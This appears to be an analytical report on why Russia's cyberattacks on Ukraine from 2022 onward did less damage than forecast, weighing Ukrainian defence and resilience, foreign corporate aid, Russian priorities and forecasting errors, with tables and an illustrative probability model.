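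Healey also repeated his pre-war argument that the evidence comes from relatively peaceful years. Maschmeyer replied that the limits come from how hacking works, so they apply whatever the attacker wants, and that a more aggressive attack is even harder to control. This is true, but control matters less to an attacker who does not mind hurting bystanders. Such an attacker could give up control, as the trilemma requires, and still launch something as fast and destructive as NotPetya. Microsoft had seen no such attack by June 2022, and the trilemma alone cannot explain why.

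## How much did Ukraine's defence and resilience stop or absorb?

Some cyberattacks do little harm because defenders stop them, and others because the victims cope. Adaptive defence means detecting, blocking and removing attackers, and changing defences in response to what they do. Institutional resilience is the ability of organisations and a society to keep working, or recover quickly, after an attack succeeds. Forecasters need to distinguish between the two because a more skilful attacker might get past Ukraine's defenders and cut the power, but engineers could still restore it by closing circuit breakers by hand.

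The public evidence is better for Ukraine's resilience than for its defence, because outsiders can time how long an outage lasts, but often only the defenders know about an attack they stopped.

### Stopping attacks

Ukraine's clearest defensive success came in April 2022, when its computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, and the security company ESET caught Sandworm's attempt to black out a region. In *Russia's War in Ukraine*, a study for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, Black (2023) sees the quick detection as a sign that Ukraine had improved its monitoring of industrial equipment since the blackouts of 2015 and 2016. Black adds that Ukraine and its foreign partners stopped destructive malware at a shipping company in Lviv.

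Stopping the April attack may have prevented less harm than the hackers intended, because engineers had ended both earlier blackouts within hours. Sandworm's wipers might have made an April blackout longer, but there is no evidence in the record that it would have lasted weeks.

Ukraine had been strengthening its defences for years. Officials estimated that the share of software on the country's networks that was pirated or too old to receive security fixes fell from more than 80% in 2014 to 20% in 2020 (Schroeder 2025, *Building the digital front line*). In May 2021 the government opened a new centre for its national response teams and the staff who monitor networks. Black notes that Russian hackers mostly got in with stolen passwords and known flaws, and infers that routine precautions, such as prompt updates and two-step logins, probably did much to keep them out. The evidence is indirect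 because Ukraine keeps most of its defensive work secret.

In December 2021, specialists from US Cyber Command joined Ukrainian staff in a "hunt forward" mission, the American term for searching a partner's important networks for intruders, in this case Russian ones. According to the Financial Times, which Black cites, they removed destructive malware from the networks of Ukrainian Railways before the invasion, which kept trains available to people who fled. Black thinks such missions almost certainly removed other Russian footholds too, but says their exact effect is difficult to measure.

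Microsoft can spot new malware quickly because it automatically analyses security data from customers around the world. On 23 February 2022 it alerted the Ukrainian and US governments to HermeticWiper. According to *Silicon Shadow* (Bassett, 2024), the White House then put the company in touch with defenders in other countries so that they could block the wiper too. The alert did not save every system, and nobody knows how many it protected, if any.

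Ukraine, its allies and the companies also exchanged intelligence about Russian methods. Beecroft (2022) interviewed participants for *Evaluating the International Support to Ukrainian Cyber Defense* and found that they needed this exchange because none of them had a complete picture of the attacks.

Ukrainian officials told Beecroft that foreign help had been vital and made it possible to stop the April attack on the grid. Black gives "the lion's share of credit" to Ukraine. The two views are compatible if foreign help multiplied what Ukraine could already do. *Private-public initiatives for cybersecurity* (Axon, Saunders and colleagues, 2025), a study based on interviews and discussions with 12 experts from the helping side, found that a country needs enough skilled people of its own to use donated tools. Even in Ukraine, some donations were incompatible with existing systems or went unused.

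### Absorbing attacks

Ukraine's internet has many owners, no single technical centre and many connections to other countries. When hackers disrupted Triolan and Ukrtelecom, other providers' networks kept running and engineers soon restored most service. Bateman credits this resilience to the networks' decentralised ownership and design, the speed of the engineers, cooperation between companies, earlier spending on security and the availability of satellite links. In early March, regulators let customers of one mobile operator use another's network in an emergency.

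The best evidence that this structure mattered is that the network as a whole kept working through missile strikes, shelling and power cuts, which caused far more internet outages than hackers did. Better malware detection can't explain that, because it doesn't protect equipment from missiles or shelling.

Ukraine's mobile phone network was more concentrated than its broadband, as the attack on Kyivstar showed. Forecasters who counted the country's internet providers in 2022 to judge its resilience would have been right about broadband but too optimistic about mobile phones.

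Ukraine's power system was resilient because it had old equipment and practised staff who could still switch substations by hand. Backups made data more resilient too, and before the invasion Ukraine moved some equipment and backups to safer places. The government also planned for quick repairs. Most of its response teams were based around Kyiv, and on the day of the invasion the teams reportedly dispersed to regional offices so that they would not have to cross a war zone to reach a victim.

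### Moving the state's data abroad

At the start of 2022, Ukraine's government kept most of its data on servers in its own buildings, within reach of both hackers and missiles. Beecroft calls this the most prominent known weakness in the country's resilience. The law prevented the state from storing this data with foreign cloud companies. Parliament changed it on 17 February, a week before the invasion.

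As the invasion began, Ukraine's ambassador in London met a manager from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, to plan how to move data abroad. Within three days AWS had delivered portable storage devices to Ukraine, and within four months it had moved 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes). According to Bassett, the data came from 42 government authorities and 24 universities, among others, and included tax and property records. PrivatBank, which serves 40% of the population, moved 270 applications from 3,500 servers in under 45 days. Microsoft and Google helped other organisations to move.

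The move protected data from physical destruction. Missiles reportedly hit government data centres, and Russian troops seized others in occupied Kherson, according to *Ukraine's Cyber Defence Evolution* (2026), a brief from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. The move's effect against hackers is less clear. Ukrainian officials said in late 2022 that not one state register had stopped operating, but two years later hackers took the Ministry of Justice's registers offline, including the property register. AWS had received property records in 2022, so a copy abroad evidently did not guarantee that the service would keep running.

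Cloud storage also came too late for some victims. Kyivstar signed an agreement on 4 December 2023 to move data to AWS, but hackers disabled the company eight days later. Black warns that cloud systems will attract more hackers, because hacking becomes the enemy's only way to attack data that missiles can no longer reach.

### What was ready on the first day

Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's company SpaceX, could not have reduced the impact of the Viasat attack on 24 February, because the first terminals did not arrive until 28 February. Even so, it is often cited to explain why the attack did so little damage. Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's minister for digital transformation, asked Musk for help on Twitter on 26 February, and Musk replied within 12 hours that the service was on. SpaceX's president said the company had been preparing for weeks and treated the tweet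 as the official permission it had been waiting for. Starlink later became essential to the army, the government and many civilians.

The move to the cloud can't explain what happened in the first days either. By the time PrivatBank had finished moving, Russia's destructive attacks had already fallen far below their initial rate.

The explanation for the first days has to be what Ukraine already had, such as landlines, trained responders, backups, manual controls and networks that the Americans had helped to search. Black thinks Russia's WhisperGate attack in January was probably a mistake, because it used up access to Ukrainian networks and alerted defenders around the world more than a month before the invasion. Axon and colleagues say Russia also launched few advanced attacks early in the war, which gave Ukraine and its partners time to strengthen their defences. Some of the protection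 that people credit with defeating Russia's cyber campaign was therefore possible only because the campaign started weakly.

Forecasters could have accounted for some of this in January 2022. The manual switching of 2015 and 2016 and the arrival of US and British cyber experts were public knowledge. The scale of the companies' help was much harder to foresee. Schroeder found that even the companies were unprepared for the role they took on.

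### Telling defence from resilience

Attacks that got through but achieved little show resilience at work, because by then the defenders had failed to stop them.

| Attack | Did defenders stop it? | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Malware in railway networks, before the invasion | Reportedly yes | Defenders removed it before the hackers used it |
| HermeticWiper, February 2022 | Partly at best; it damaged about 300 systems | Unclear, since few victims are known |
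| Viasat, February 2022 | No | By Ukraine's account, the army's landlines |
| Triolan and Ukrtelecom, March 2022 | No | Other providers, and repairs within a day or two |
| Regional power utility, April 2022 | Yes | Defenders caught it in progress |
| Substations, October 2022 | No | Power returned within two hours |
| Kyivstar, December 2023 | No | Other operators, Wi-Fi and the army's separate links |
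| State registers, December 2024 | No | Very little; full recovery took about a month |

Resilience had more visible effect than defence in this list, but defence didn't necessarily matter less. A list of publicly known attacks leaves out most of those that defenders stopped early. The table would look the same even if they had blocked a hundred attacks for each one that got through.

The table suggests that Ukraine coped well when people had a substitute, such as another internet provider or a hand-operated switch. It seems to have coped worse when millions of people depended on one mobile operator, and worst when only one office could record the sale of a house.

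Official incident counts are an uncertain measure of defence. According to figures quoted by Axon and colleagues, Ukraine recorded 2,194 cyber incidents in 2022 and classed 1,048 as major or critical. In 2023 it recorded 2,554 and classed 367 as that serious. The serious share fell from 48% to 14%, although 2023 included the Kyivstar attack. Defenders catching attacks earlier could explain the fall, but so could a Russian switch to spying or a change in how officials classified incidents.

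Total incident counts are even weaker evidence of how much Ukraine's defence stopped. CERT-UA identified more than 5,600 incidents in 2025 by early December, over twice as many as in all of 2023, according to ESTDEV's *Two years Tallinn Mechanism continuous cooperation counters cyber threats* (2025). Russia may have attacked more often, but a team with better tools also detects attacks it would previously have missed.

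### Who supplied the evidence

Most of the evidence about Ukraine's defence comes from people with a reason to praise it. Microsoft was supplying much of a new form of collective defence when it announced that this defence had "proven stronger than offensive cyber capabilities". Bassett, who argues that American technology companies were decisive, acknowledges that much of the public data comes from the companies' own reports. Lee, Amrani and Aungsusuknarumol (2024) attribute Russia's limited success partly to assistance led by private companies, and Lee worked for the Cyber Defense Assistance Collaborative, which provides such assistance.

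Independent researchers depend on the same people. Beecroft interviewed staff from Microsoft, Google, Cloudflare, BAE Systems and the British Foreign Office, plus one Ukrainian official, and warns that the findings lean towards work participants were willing to discuss. Axon and colleagues spoke to no Ukrainians. Companies also gain from a reputation for protecting Ukraine. Schroeder quotes an investor as saying that nobody would look at a product without "Tested in Ukraine" stamped on it.

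The Ukrainian government wants to appear to be coping, but it also has to show donors that it still needs help. It has good military reasons for secrecy too. A hacker who wipes a network usually loses access to it and can't see how much damage the attack did. Ukraine therefore publishes details of Russian tools but seldom says which organisations were disrupted or for how long. This denies Russia feedback, but it also prevents outsiders from checking Ukraine's claims.

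Claims about what happened in these attacks have much stronger support than claims about what would have happened without a company's help. CERT-UA and ESET both reported the malware from the April 2022 attack, and anyone could see that Ukrtelecom's customers were back online the day after its network was attacked. James Lewis of CSIS named Ukraine's defences as the "primary reason" for the limited effect of Russia's cyberattacks. He may be right, but he wrote in 2022 from public information, most of which then came from the defenders.

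### What the help cost and who paid

Beecroft and Black both describe who helped Ukraine, but neither gives a total for the help. Before the war, foreign governments had paid for training and legal reform. After the invasion, the British Foreign Office began paying security companies to work for Ukrainian agencies, and the agencies chose the tasks. The US Agency for International Development also paid for private security services, and other governments donated hardware. Many companies provided their services for free. Beecroft thought these companies would accept some lost revenue but would eventually need compensation, and Black recommended subsidies to keep their help going.

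Other sources give partial figures. Microsoft promised technical aid up to the end of 2024 with a stated value of more than $540 million, though the services may have cost Microsoft less to provide. The US government gave more than $82 million in cyber aid over two years, according to The Record's *Western cyber aid to Ukraine faces strain as Russia's war drags on*. Britain's first package, which the government initially kept secret to protect the work, was worth £6.35 million, according to ITPro's *UK's £6m cyber support package for Ukraine revealed for first time*. If these figures are roughly comparable, Microsoft's aid was several times the US government's.

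The largest government sum came too late to explain why Russia's cyberattacks achieved so little in 2022, though it may be protecting Ukraine now. In December 2023 a group of Western countries set up the Tallinn Mechanism to coordinate civilian cyber aid, which pays for equipment, training, incident response and satellite terminals. They had committed €302.6 million by March 2026, according to the Italian Foreign Ministry's *Statement from 9th Tallinn Mechanism Meeting* (2026). Turning commitments into working systems also takes time. EU Cyber Direct's *From national initiatives to regional impact* (2026) reports that the mechanism's project office completed seven projects, worth nearly €6 million, in its first year.

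### Could another country count on the same help?

Companies told Schroeder that they helped Ukraine mainly because they saw a clear victim and a clear aggressor. They also had staff and customers there to protect, and the work let them watch Russian hackers closely, which one executive called "a gold mine". Few had much to lose in Russia. Schroeder cites a study of 18 American technology companies that supported Ukraine's battlefield operations, infrastructure or government, and none of them had significant economic ties to Russia.

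These motives fade or change. Axon and colleagues heard concern that the "outrage factor" was weakening and that companies would find free help harder to justify. In *What the Russian Invasion Reveals About the Future of Cyber Warfare* (Bateman, Beecroft and Wilde, 2022), Beecroft said free services could not continue indefinitely and might not extend to other wars. Companies later told Schroeder they wanted to stay in Ukraine but would need payment.

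Starlink showed how much could depend on one supplier. Terminals at the front failed in large numbers in late September 2022. The next month Musk said SpaceX would stop providing the service for free, and he refused to activate it for a Ukrainian operation against Russia's Black Sea fleet, according to NATO CCDCOE. A 2025 CCDCOE survey of people from 21 Ukrainian organisations found that more than 85% of the organisations relied heavily on American technology companies. Several experts said changing supplier would mean rebuilding their systems from scratch. Most respondents still thought Russian attacks were a bigger danger than keeping data abroad.

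Taiwan has more advanced technology than Ukraine and could plan for such help in advance, which Ukraine mostly did not. But many of the companies that helped Ukraine sell or manufacture in China, so helping Taiwan could cost them far more. Western companies with long experience of Russian hackers may also know less about Chinese ones. AWS could bring its storage devices into Ukraine by land, but Taiwan is an island, and in a war China might blockade it or cut the undersea cables that connect it to the rest of the world. Data stored abroad would then be safe, but Taiwan could not reach it. Black therefore advises Taiwan to move important data before a crisis and notes that Taiwan is trying to build its own equivalent of Starlink.

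A poorer country might have more trouble attracting help and using it. Russia's frequent attacks had brought security companies to Ukraine since at least 2014, so they already knew its networks and officials. Corruption had put some companies off until Ukraine reformed how the state buys software and other goods. Ukraine also had enough specialists to install much of what it received, though fewer than it needed. A country could prepare by training staff, allowing the state to store data abroad and signing contracts before a crisis. The European Union is creating a reserve of security companies that agree in advance to respond to major attacks, and Ukraine has begun the process of joining. A government with such a contract would depend less on public sympathy, but it would still need staff who could use the help.

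## Did Russia hold back or prefer other weapons?

Ukraine's defences and resilience can explain why attacks failed or did little harm, but not why Russia never launched others. Some commentators thought Russia was holding back, while others thought it had better ways to destroy things and better uses for its hackers. By early May 2022, Russia Matters' *Why Hasn't Russia Unleashed 'Cybergeddon' in Its War on Ukraine?* (2022) had collected seven possible reasons for Russia's apparent restraint.

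Most of these reasons concern what Russia wanted, which tools it preferred and what it chose not to do. Russia has not published its decisions, so outsiders have to infer its motives from what its hackers did. Their behaviour fits fairly well with the explanations that Russia had missiles and shells that destroyed things more reliably than cyberattacks, and that it avoided destructive attacks on NATO countries. It fits badly with the ideas that Russia spared Ukraine's networks or kept the invasion secret from its hackers.

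### A quick victory and intact networks

Russian leaders apparently expected the war to be short. If so, they had little need for large cyberattacks and good reason not to wreck systems they expected to control soon. Christopher Whyte, a political scientist quoted by Russia Matters, called this the logic of "don't break what you're about to buy". Russian troops also used Ukrainian phone networks to coordinate their movements, according to intercepted transmissions cited by Chris Krebs, a former head of CISA. Nadiya Kostyuk and Erik Gartzke, in *Why Cyber Dogs Have Yet to Bark Loudly in Russia’s Invasion*, add that some soldiers navigated with Google Maps because their paper maps were out of date.

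Russia's cyberattacks peaked in the first week. If Russia had been sparing networks for these reasons, the attacks should have increased once the quick victory failed to come. Bateman therefore gives this explanation low importance, and points out that Russia did not act as if it wanted to keep Ukrainian infrastructure. Hackers attacked communications from the first day, and missiles hit data centres and broadcast towers. Three months after Russian troops took Mariupol, most of the remaining residents still had no electricity or running water. Kherson was an exception. Russia captured it intact, and the occupiers rerouted its internet traffic through Russia to censor and monitor it.

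The power grid fits the explanation better. Sandworm had been inside the network since February or earlier, but it tried to black out a region only in April, after Russian troops had withdrawn from around Kyiv. Its commanders may have told it to wait, or it may not have been ready. Any restraint had ended within six weeks of the invasion.

Russia may have lifted its restrictions in March and then found that its hackers had few prepared attacks left. If so, capacity rather than restraint limited its cyberattacks for the rest of 2022.

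Wilde (2022), in *Cyber Operations in Ukraine*, suggests that only the FSB held back. It had long treated Ukraine as its own territory, so it may have been reluctant to damage infrastructure that Russia would need. Microsoft attributed all the destructive attacks that supported the war effort in 2022 to the GRU. This fits Wilde's suggestion, but it could equally reflect a division of labour between the agencies. In May, Putin reportedly put the GRU in charge of intelligence on Ukraine. If the FSB's caution had been holding the GRU back, destructive attacks should then have become more frequent, but they had almost stopped by August. The GRU may not have gained control of the FSB's own hackers, though, so the FSB may still have been withholding some tools and access.

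### Hackers who did not know

Krebs also suggested that the Kremlin had confined its planning to a small group that may have excluded the security services' hackers. The early peak in attacks counts against this explanation too, since unprepared hackers should have improved with time.

The opening attacks also needed long preparation, and Microsoft traced the first signs of it to March 2021. Hackers could have done much of this work without knowing that Russia would invade. But the GRU attacked Viasat an hour before Russian troops crossed the border, so someone had almost certainly told at least one team when to strike.

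Secrecy may still have done some damage. If only a few teams learned the invasion date, the others could not prepare attacks to support particular battles. Wilde thinks excessive secrecy hurt Russia in the opening days, which Russian military writers consider decisive for this kind of warfare. That could help explain why the first week did not go better for Russia, but not why the summer was so quiet, since every hacker in the GRU had known about the war for months by then.

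### Missiles and shells

Lonergan and colleagues argued on 7 March 2022 that, once the war had begun, Russia could destroy a substation with artillery more easily than its hackers could disable it from Moscow. They also argued that hacking rarely adds much to results on the battlefield. Attacks that take little effort distract people but bring few tangible gains, while attacks that could shut down air defences or military command systems take years to prepare. The United States had used "cyber bombs" against the Islamic State with ambiguous results, and there was little evidence that hacking had given Russia an operational advantage in Ukraine in 2014.

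Before the invasion, cyberattacks had several advantages over missiles for Russia. They could cause damage in Kyiv without anyone crossing the border, Moscow could deny responsibility, and the victims could often reverse the effects. Bateman explains how the war removed these advantages. Russia could now fire missiles at any part of Ukraine. Observers blamed Russia for every significant cyberattack anyway, and its bombing of civilians had already ruined its reputation. Russia also soon stopped trying to limit the damage it caused.

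If this explanation is right, hacking was most useful just before the invasion and in its first hours, so attacks should have peaked then and faded, as they did. But limited capacity would have produced the same early peak, so the timing can't show which of the two mattered more.

Russian hackers kept attacking telecoms, power and transport even though missiles could hit all three, which is evidence against the stricter claim that missiles made hacking redundant. Sandworm's October 2022 blackout coincided with missile strikes on the same city. Destructive cyberattacks also became more frequent that month, just as Russia stepped up its missile campaign. If Russia had been replacing cyberattacks with missiles, they should have become rarer.

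Missiles therefore seem to have made hacking less valuable to Russia, but Russia didn't give it up. Its hackers couldn't have been reassigned to missile strikes, so Russia lost little by letting them keep trying. An attacker without missiles would have a stronger reason to rely on hacking.

### Spying

Kostyuk and Gartzke argue that cyber operations and military force serve different purposes. Armies can seize territory, destroy enemy forces and terrorise a population, while hackers are better at gathering intelligence, stealing technology and influencing opinion. In a statistical study of rival countries from 2000 to 2010, Kostyuk and Gartzke found that governments mostly used cyber operations and force independently, and rarely used one to replace or support the other, partly because the two are hard to coordinate.

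They think Russia gained more from listening to Ukraine's networks than it would have from shutting them down. A destructive attack usually ends the hackers' access, so it would also have deprived Russia of some of that intelligence. Wilde suggests that even the Viasat attack may have been partly meant to push Ukrainian forces onto channels that Russia could monitor more easily.

Kostyuk and Gartzke reject the idea that Russia was saving its best cyberattacks for later. They argue that the best time to use them was in the first weeks, when Russian forces were suffering heavy losses and missing their objectives. Because Russia had been inside Ukrainian networks for most of a decade and probably had access to more targets than it had attacked, they also infer that it chose not to do more damage. This inference is weaker, because hackers who can read a power company's email can't necessarily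 open its circuit breakers. Their statistics also end five years before the first blackout caused by hackers.

Counts from the first months of the war disagree about whether Russian hackers mostly spied:

| Who counted | Period | Spying | Disruption or destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukrainian government, cited by Bateman | First four months of the war | 242 | 56 |
| CyberPeace Institute, cited by Bateman | Late February to October 2022 | 43 data thefts | 15 destructive attacks and 103 disruptive ones, mostly minor |
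| CSIS | 29 November 2021 to 9 May 2022 | 10 of 47 incidents | 27 of 47 incidents were disruptive |

CSIS and the CyberPeace Institute both relied on publicly known incidents, which probably undercount spying, because copying files is easier to hide than taking down a website. The Ukrainian government could see more, so its figures are probably the best guide. But it put another 498 operations into categories such as "intrusion", which leave the hackers' goal unclear.

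Microsoft found that 64% of Russian activity against known targets from late February to June 2022 was aimed at Ukraine. This figure shows how Russia divided its hacking between Ukraine and other countries, but it does not settle whether Russia held back or preferred other weapons, because it does not separate spying from destruction. Microsoft separately counted attempts to break into accounts on its online services, such as Office 365, and only 2% of those targeted Ukraine.

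There is stronger evidence that Russia later shifted towards spying. *Russia's Cyber Tactics H1 2023* (2023), by Ukraine's cybersecurity agency, SSSCIP, described a move towards espionage and influence operations. The Record reported that the agency's response team analysed 1,739 incidents in the first half of 2024, almost 20% more than in its comparison period, and found that hackers were concentrating on organisations directly connected to the war effort. But the number of critical, high-impact incidents fell in 2024, according to *Ukraine war*, an article by Estonia's state cybersecurity agency, RIA. The head of SSSCIP told RIA, in *SSSCIP chief*, that Russian hackers now tried to stay undetected for as long as possible.

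This shift came too late to explain the first decline in destructive attacks, which had begun by March 2022. The decline may even have caused the shift, because hackers who find it hard to replace the access they destroy have good reason to keep what remains and use it for spying.

Russia did not give up destructive cyberattacks either. Infosecurity Magazine's *Russia Shifts Cyber Focus to Battlefield Intelligence in Ukraine* reports on a paper for the British defence institute RUSI in which Black found that destructive attacks on civilian infrastructure had not been Russia's main objective since early 2023. Black called this a relative change and noted that hackers still attacked infrastructure of no immediate intelligence value. The attacks on Kyivstar and the state registers came in December 2023 and December 2024, after the shift had begun.

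Spying by hackers also seems to have helped Russia's army less than one might expect. Bateman cites field research which found that only drones consistently gave Russian artillery reasonably timely and accurate targets. The research found no evidence that hackers were locating Ukrainian units for the artillery. Russia may still have hoped for better results, so we can infer little about its motives from these findings. But they weaken the claim that spying was clearly the better use of its hackers.

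### Doctrine

Wilde argues that Western analysts misjudged Russia partly because they assumed it thought about hacking as they did. Russian officials rarely use the word "cyber" and write instead of "information confrontation". This term covers propaganda and psychological pressure as well as attacks on networks, and the activity continues in both peace and war. A 2011 defence ministry document defined information war to include damaging an enemy's computer systems, destabilising its society and forcing its government to make decisions that suit its opponent.

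Russia's institutions reflect this approach. The Information Operations Troops, Russia's nearest equivalent to US Cyber Command, were about six to eight years old when the invasion began and seem to have concentrated on countering propaganda. The most skilled hackers worked for the FSB and the GRU. Wilde thinks organisations built for a permanent struggle probably lacked the extra capacity a conventional war demands.

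The doctrine still allowed for attacks on networks at the start of a war. Russian theorists wanted to plant malware in advance and then, just before or during the first attacks, cut the enemy off from outside information, disrupt its money supply and flood its people with disinformation. Russia's actions in February 2022 looked somewhat like an attempt to do this. The doctrine can help explain why the cyberattacks came early, but not why they achieved so little.

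Bateman found little sign that hackers supported propaganda, which they should have done extensively if influencing minds was the priority. The CyberPeace Institute recorded only five cases in which hackers stole and published Ukrainian data, compared with 63 involving Russian data. In March 2022, hackers broke into a television channel's website and posted a still from a faked video of Zelensky urging surrender, but the video convinced few people.

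Russia did run large propaganda campaigns by other means. Kostyuk and Gartzke report that by the end of March 2022, Ukraine's security service had shut down five operations with a total of 100,000 fake social media accounts. But running fake accounts takes different skills from breaking into a power company, so these campaigns probably did not occupy many of the hackers who could have attacked the grid. Doctrine mainly helps explain why Russia had not built a larger force for wartime attacks, so it is partly an explanation of limited capacity.

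### Avoiding a war with NATO

In May 2022, American and allied officials disagreed about why Putin had not attempted more damaging cyberattacks. According to a New York Times report quoted by Russia Matters, some thought he did not want to give NATO an excuse to enter the war, because his army was already struggling in Ukraine. Others thought he was saving an attack on a NATO country for later.

For most of 2022, Russia spied on NATO countries but avoided doing serious damage there, as we would expect if it feared escalation. Nearly two-thirds of the Russian espionage targets that Microsoft identified outside Ukraine were in NATO countries, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Microsoft also found that Russia had been careful to confine its wipers to particular networks inside Ukraine. This fits the Department of Homeland Security's pre-war judgement that Russia would be very reluctant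 to launch such attacks on the United States.

The restraint had limits. The Viasat attack disrupted internet service in several NATO countries on the first day, though Russia may not have expected it to spread so far. In October 2022 the GRU used ransomware called Prestige against transport and logistics companies in Ukraine and Poland. Microsoft saw this as a precedent for destructive attacks on companies abroad that help supply Ukraine. The attack on Polish energy sites in December 2025 went further, whichever Russian agency was responsible.

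Russia may have felt able to go this far because governments have rarely treated cyberattacks as acts of war. Levite (2023), in *Integrating Cyber Into Warfighting*, notes that even attacks on critical infrastructure have not so far been treated that way, although NATO has been moving towards the position that one that killed many people might be. A Russian government that understood this would have feared causing a deadly blackout more than damaging some controllers.

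The idea that Russia is saving its best tools for a direct war with NATO is much harder to check. CSIS suggests that missiles let Russia damage Ukraine's infrastructure without using its most sophisticated malware, which it could then reserve for such a war. The objection that Russia would have used its reserves in early 2022 is weaker here, since these would be meant for a different enemy. But until Russia uses such tools or somebody discovers them, outsiders can't tell whether they exist.

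Fear of NATO can help explain why there was no second NotPetya. By June 2022 Russia's military hackers had been cautious about releasing wipers that could spread outside Ukraine, according to SecurityWeek's account of Microsoft's findings. NotPetya had also infected Russian companies, which gave the hackers another reason for caution. But fear of NATO can't explain why Russia launched so few successful attacks on Ukraine's power grid, because hackers can open circuit breakers in one Ukrainian city without affecting Poland.

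## How should the error be divided among the causes?

Russia's limited capacity, Ukraine's defence and resilience, and Russia's priorities each explain part of why Russian cyberattacks achieved so little. These causes overlap, so no calculation can divide the forecasting error exactly among them, but the evidence supports a rough ranking. Forecasters could have anticipated some of the causes in January 2022.

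### Bateman's 25 factors

Bateman made the most systematic attempt to weigh the causes. He listed 25 possible explanations, some his own and others from officials, companies and commentators, and tentatively rated the importance of each.

| Group of factors | High | Moderate | Low | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russian planning, organisation and doctrine | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Russian cyber capability and capacity | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
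| Russian restraint | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Russia's way of fighting | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Ukraine's digital infrastructure | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Ukraine's own cyber defences | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Foreign support | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Bateman rated six factors as highly important. Two were weaknesses in Russia's cyber forces, which were too small for a war of this size and slow to replace the capabilities they used. The other four were Ukraine's decentralised internet, its transfer of data to foreign cloud services, help from cybersecurity companies, and Starlink. He left the American and NATO operations against Russian hackers unrated because almost nothing about them was public.

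These ratings are based on argument, not measurement. For example, Bateman gave low importance to Ukraine's long practice against Russian hackers, which some commentators had credited. He reasoned that if practice gave defenders a growing advantage, state hackers everywhere would be getting worse at attacking their main targets, and they don't seem to be. He put more weight on investment in defence. Ukraine suffered three exceptionally damaging cyberattacks from 2015 to 2017 and none as serious from 2018 until the invasion, while it and its partners were building up its defences. That comparison is only suggestive, since Russia may also have attempted less in the later years.

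The number of factors in each row means little, because another analyst might have merged or split some of them. Several of the moderate factors concern Russia's poor use of stolen intelligence, which doesn't affect whether Ukraine would lose electricity. Bateman was also explaining nine months of war, while the boldest forecasts were about its first days, so Starlink and the move to the cloud came too late to explain why those forecasts failed.

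Bateman's main conclusion holds despite these objections. He thinks Russia's failure had more causes than were needed to produce it, so reversing one or two of them, even highly rated ones, would probably not have made Russia's cyber operations much more useful to its army. Sherman agrees that several explanations hold at once and criticises accounts that credit Ukraine's defences alone. He also distinguishes what Russian hackers can do from how well Russia used them in this war, because the poor results don't prove that the hackers are weak.

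### A forecast as a chain

A simple model illustrates overdetermination. Suppose that in January 2022 someone wanted to estimate the chance that a Russian cyberattack would cut off electricity to a million Ukrainians for at least three days. Russia would have to attempt the attack, have access to the right systems, and use that access to cut the power, and the outage would have to last. The chance of the whole event is the product of the probabilities of these four steps, each calculated given that the earlier steps succeeded.

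All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Link | Alarmed forecast | Revised forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Russia tries | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The hackers have the access they need | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| They cut the power | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| The outage lasts | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| All four | About 30% | About 1.4% |

The revised forecast is about 22 times lower, although it assumes Russia is just as likely to try. Restoring only the last link to 0.6 raises the total to about 8%. Restoring only the third gives about 3%, and restoring only the second gives about 2%. None of these changes brings the total close to the original 30%. Bateman makes the same point when he says that reversing one factor would not have been enough.

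The gap between the two forecasts is hard to divide among the links because a link's share depends on the order in which we lower their probabilities. If we start from the alarmed forecast and lower the last link first, the total falls from 30% to 5%, so that link seems to account for 87% of the gap. If we lower it after the others, the total falls from 8% to 1.4%, and it seems to account for only 23%.

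Logarithms avoid this problem because they turn multiplication into addition, so the order no longer matters. The second link fell by a factor of 1.6, the third by 2.3 and the last by 6. On a logarithmic scale, access accounts for about 15% of the gap, cutting the power accounts for 27%, and keeping it off accounts for 58%.

### Why the real shares can't be calculated

Nobody can fill in this table for the real war, because the forecasters of early 2022 published no such numbers and a single war isn't enough to estimate the underlying probabilities.

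Even with good estimates, the links would not each match a single cause, because a weak attacker and a strong defender both reduce the probability of the same link. In April 2022, defenders caught Sandworm inside a regional power company before it could cut the electricity. A stealthier attacker or a less watchful defender might have changed the result, so it makes no sense to assign a percentage of the failure to either side.

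One cause can also lower the probability of several links. If engineers can restore power within hours, a blackout is less likely to last, and Russia has less reason to attempt one. An outsider might then mistake Ukraine's resilience for a lack of Russian interest.

The chain describes one attack, so it also leaves out capacity, meaning how many attacks the attacker can attempt. In the revised forecast, each attempt has a 1.5% chance of causing a lasting blackout, so an attacker able to make 20 independent attempts would have about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts would not be fully independent, since the same manual switches would shorten every blackout. Russia apparently could not keep trying, but an attacker that can may be dangerous even with poor odds on each attempt.

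### Errors of method

The forecasters erred only to the extent that they could have assigned these links lower probabilities at the time. In *How Putin's Cyberwar Failed in Ukraine*, Givens, Gorbachevsky and Biernat (2023) connected the failure of the most extreme predictions, such as a blitz against power plants and air traffic control, with research on military and intelligence forecasting. That research describes several habits that would have raised the forecasters' probabilities.

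One cause is inferring what an attacker is likely to do from what it could do. A decade before the invasion, Lin's *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace* explained why this mistake is easy to make about cyberattacks. Analysts know roughly how fast an enemy tank can go, but they can't know what a cyber weapon does without taking its code apart. Many therefore imagine an enemy that has every possible weapon and makes no mistakes. They know more about their own side, so they assume it will perform about as well as usual. On those assumptions, the attacker wins even when the two sides are equally good.

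Attackers make mistakes. The Slammer worm of 2003 infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, but it would have spread faster without a faulty random number generator. Nobody could have known about the fault without reading the code. Sandworm's mistake with the relays near Kyiv in 2016 was similar. Lin allowed that the bleakest view of an enemy's intentions might be correct, and he did not conclude that the threat was small. In Ukraine that view was largely right, because Russia tried to black out a region.

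Worst-case scenarios are useful for planning if people don't mistake them for forecasts. The day after the invasion, the Carnegie Endowment described the "most dangerous" plausible Russian actions against countries that opposed the war, including indiscriminate cyberattacks at a pace that might erode public support for those countries' policy. It stressed that these were not the worst events imaginable. A reader who remembered the scenario but forgot that it was labeled "most dangerous" would have mistaken it for Carnegie's forecast.

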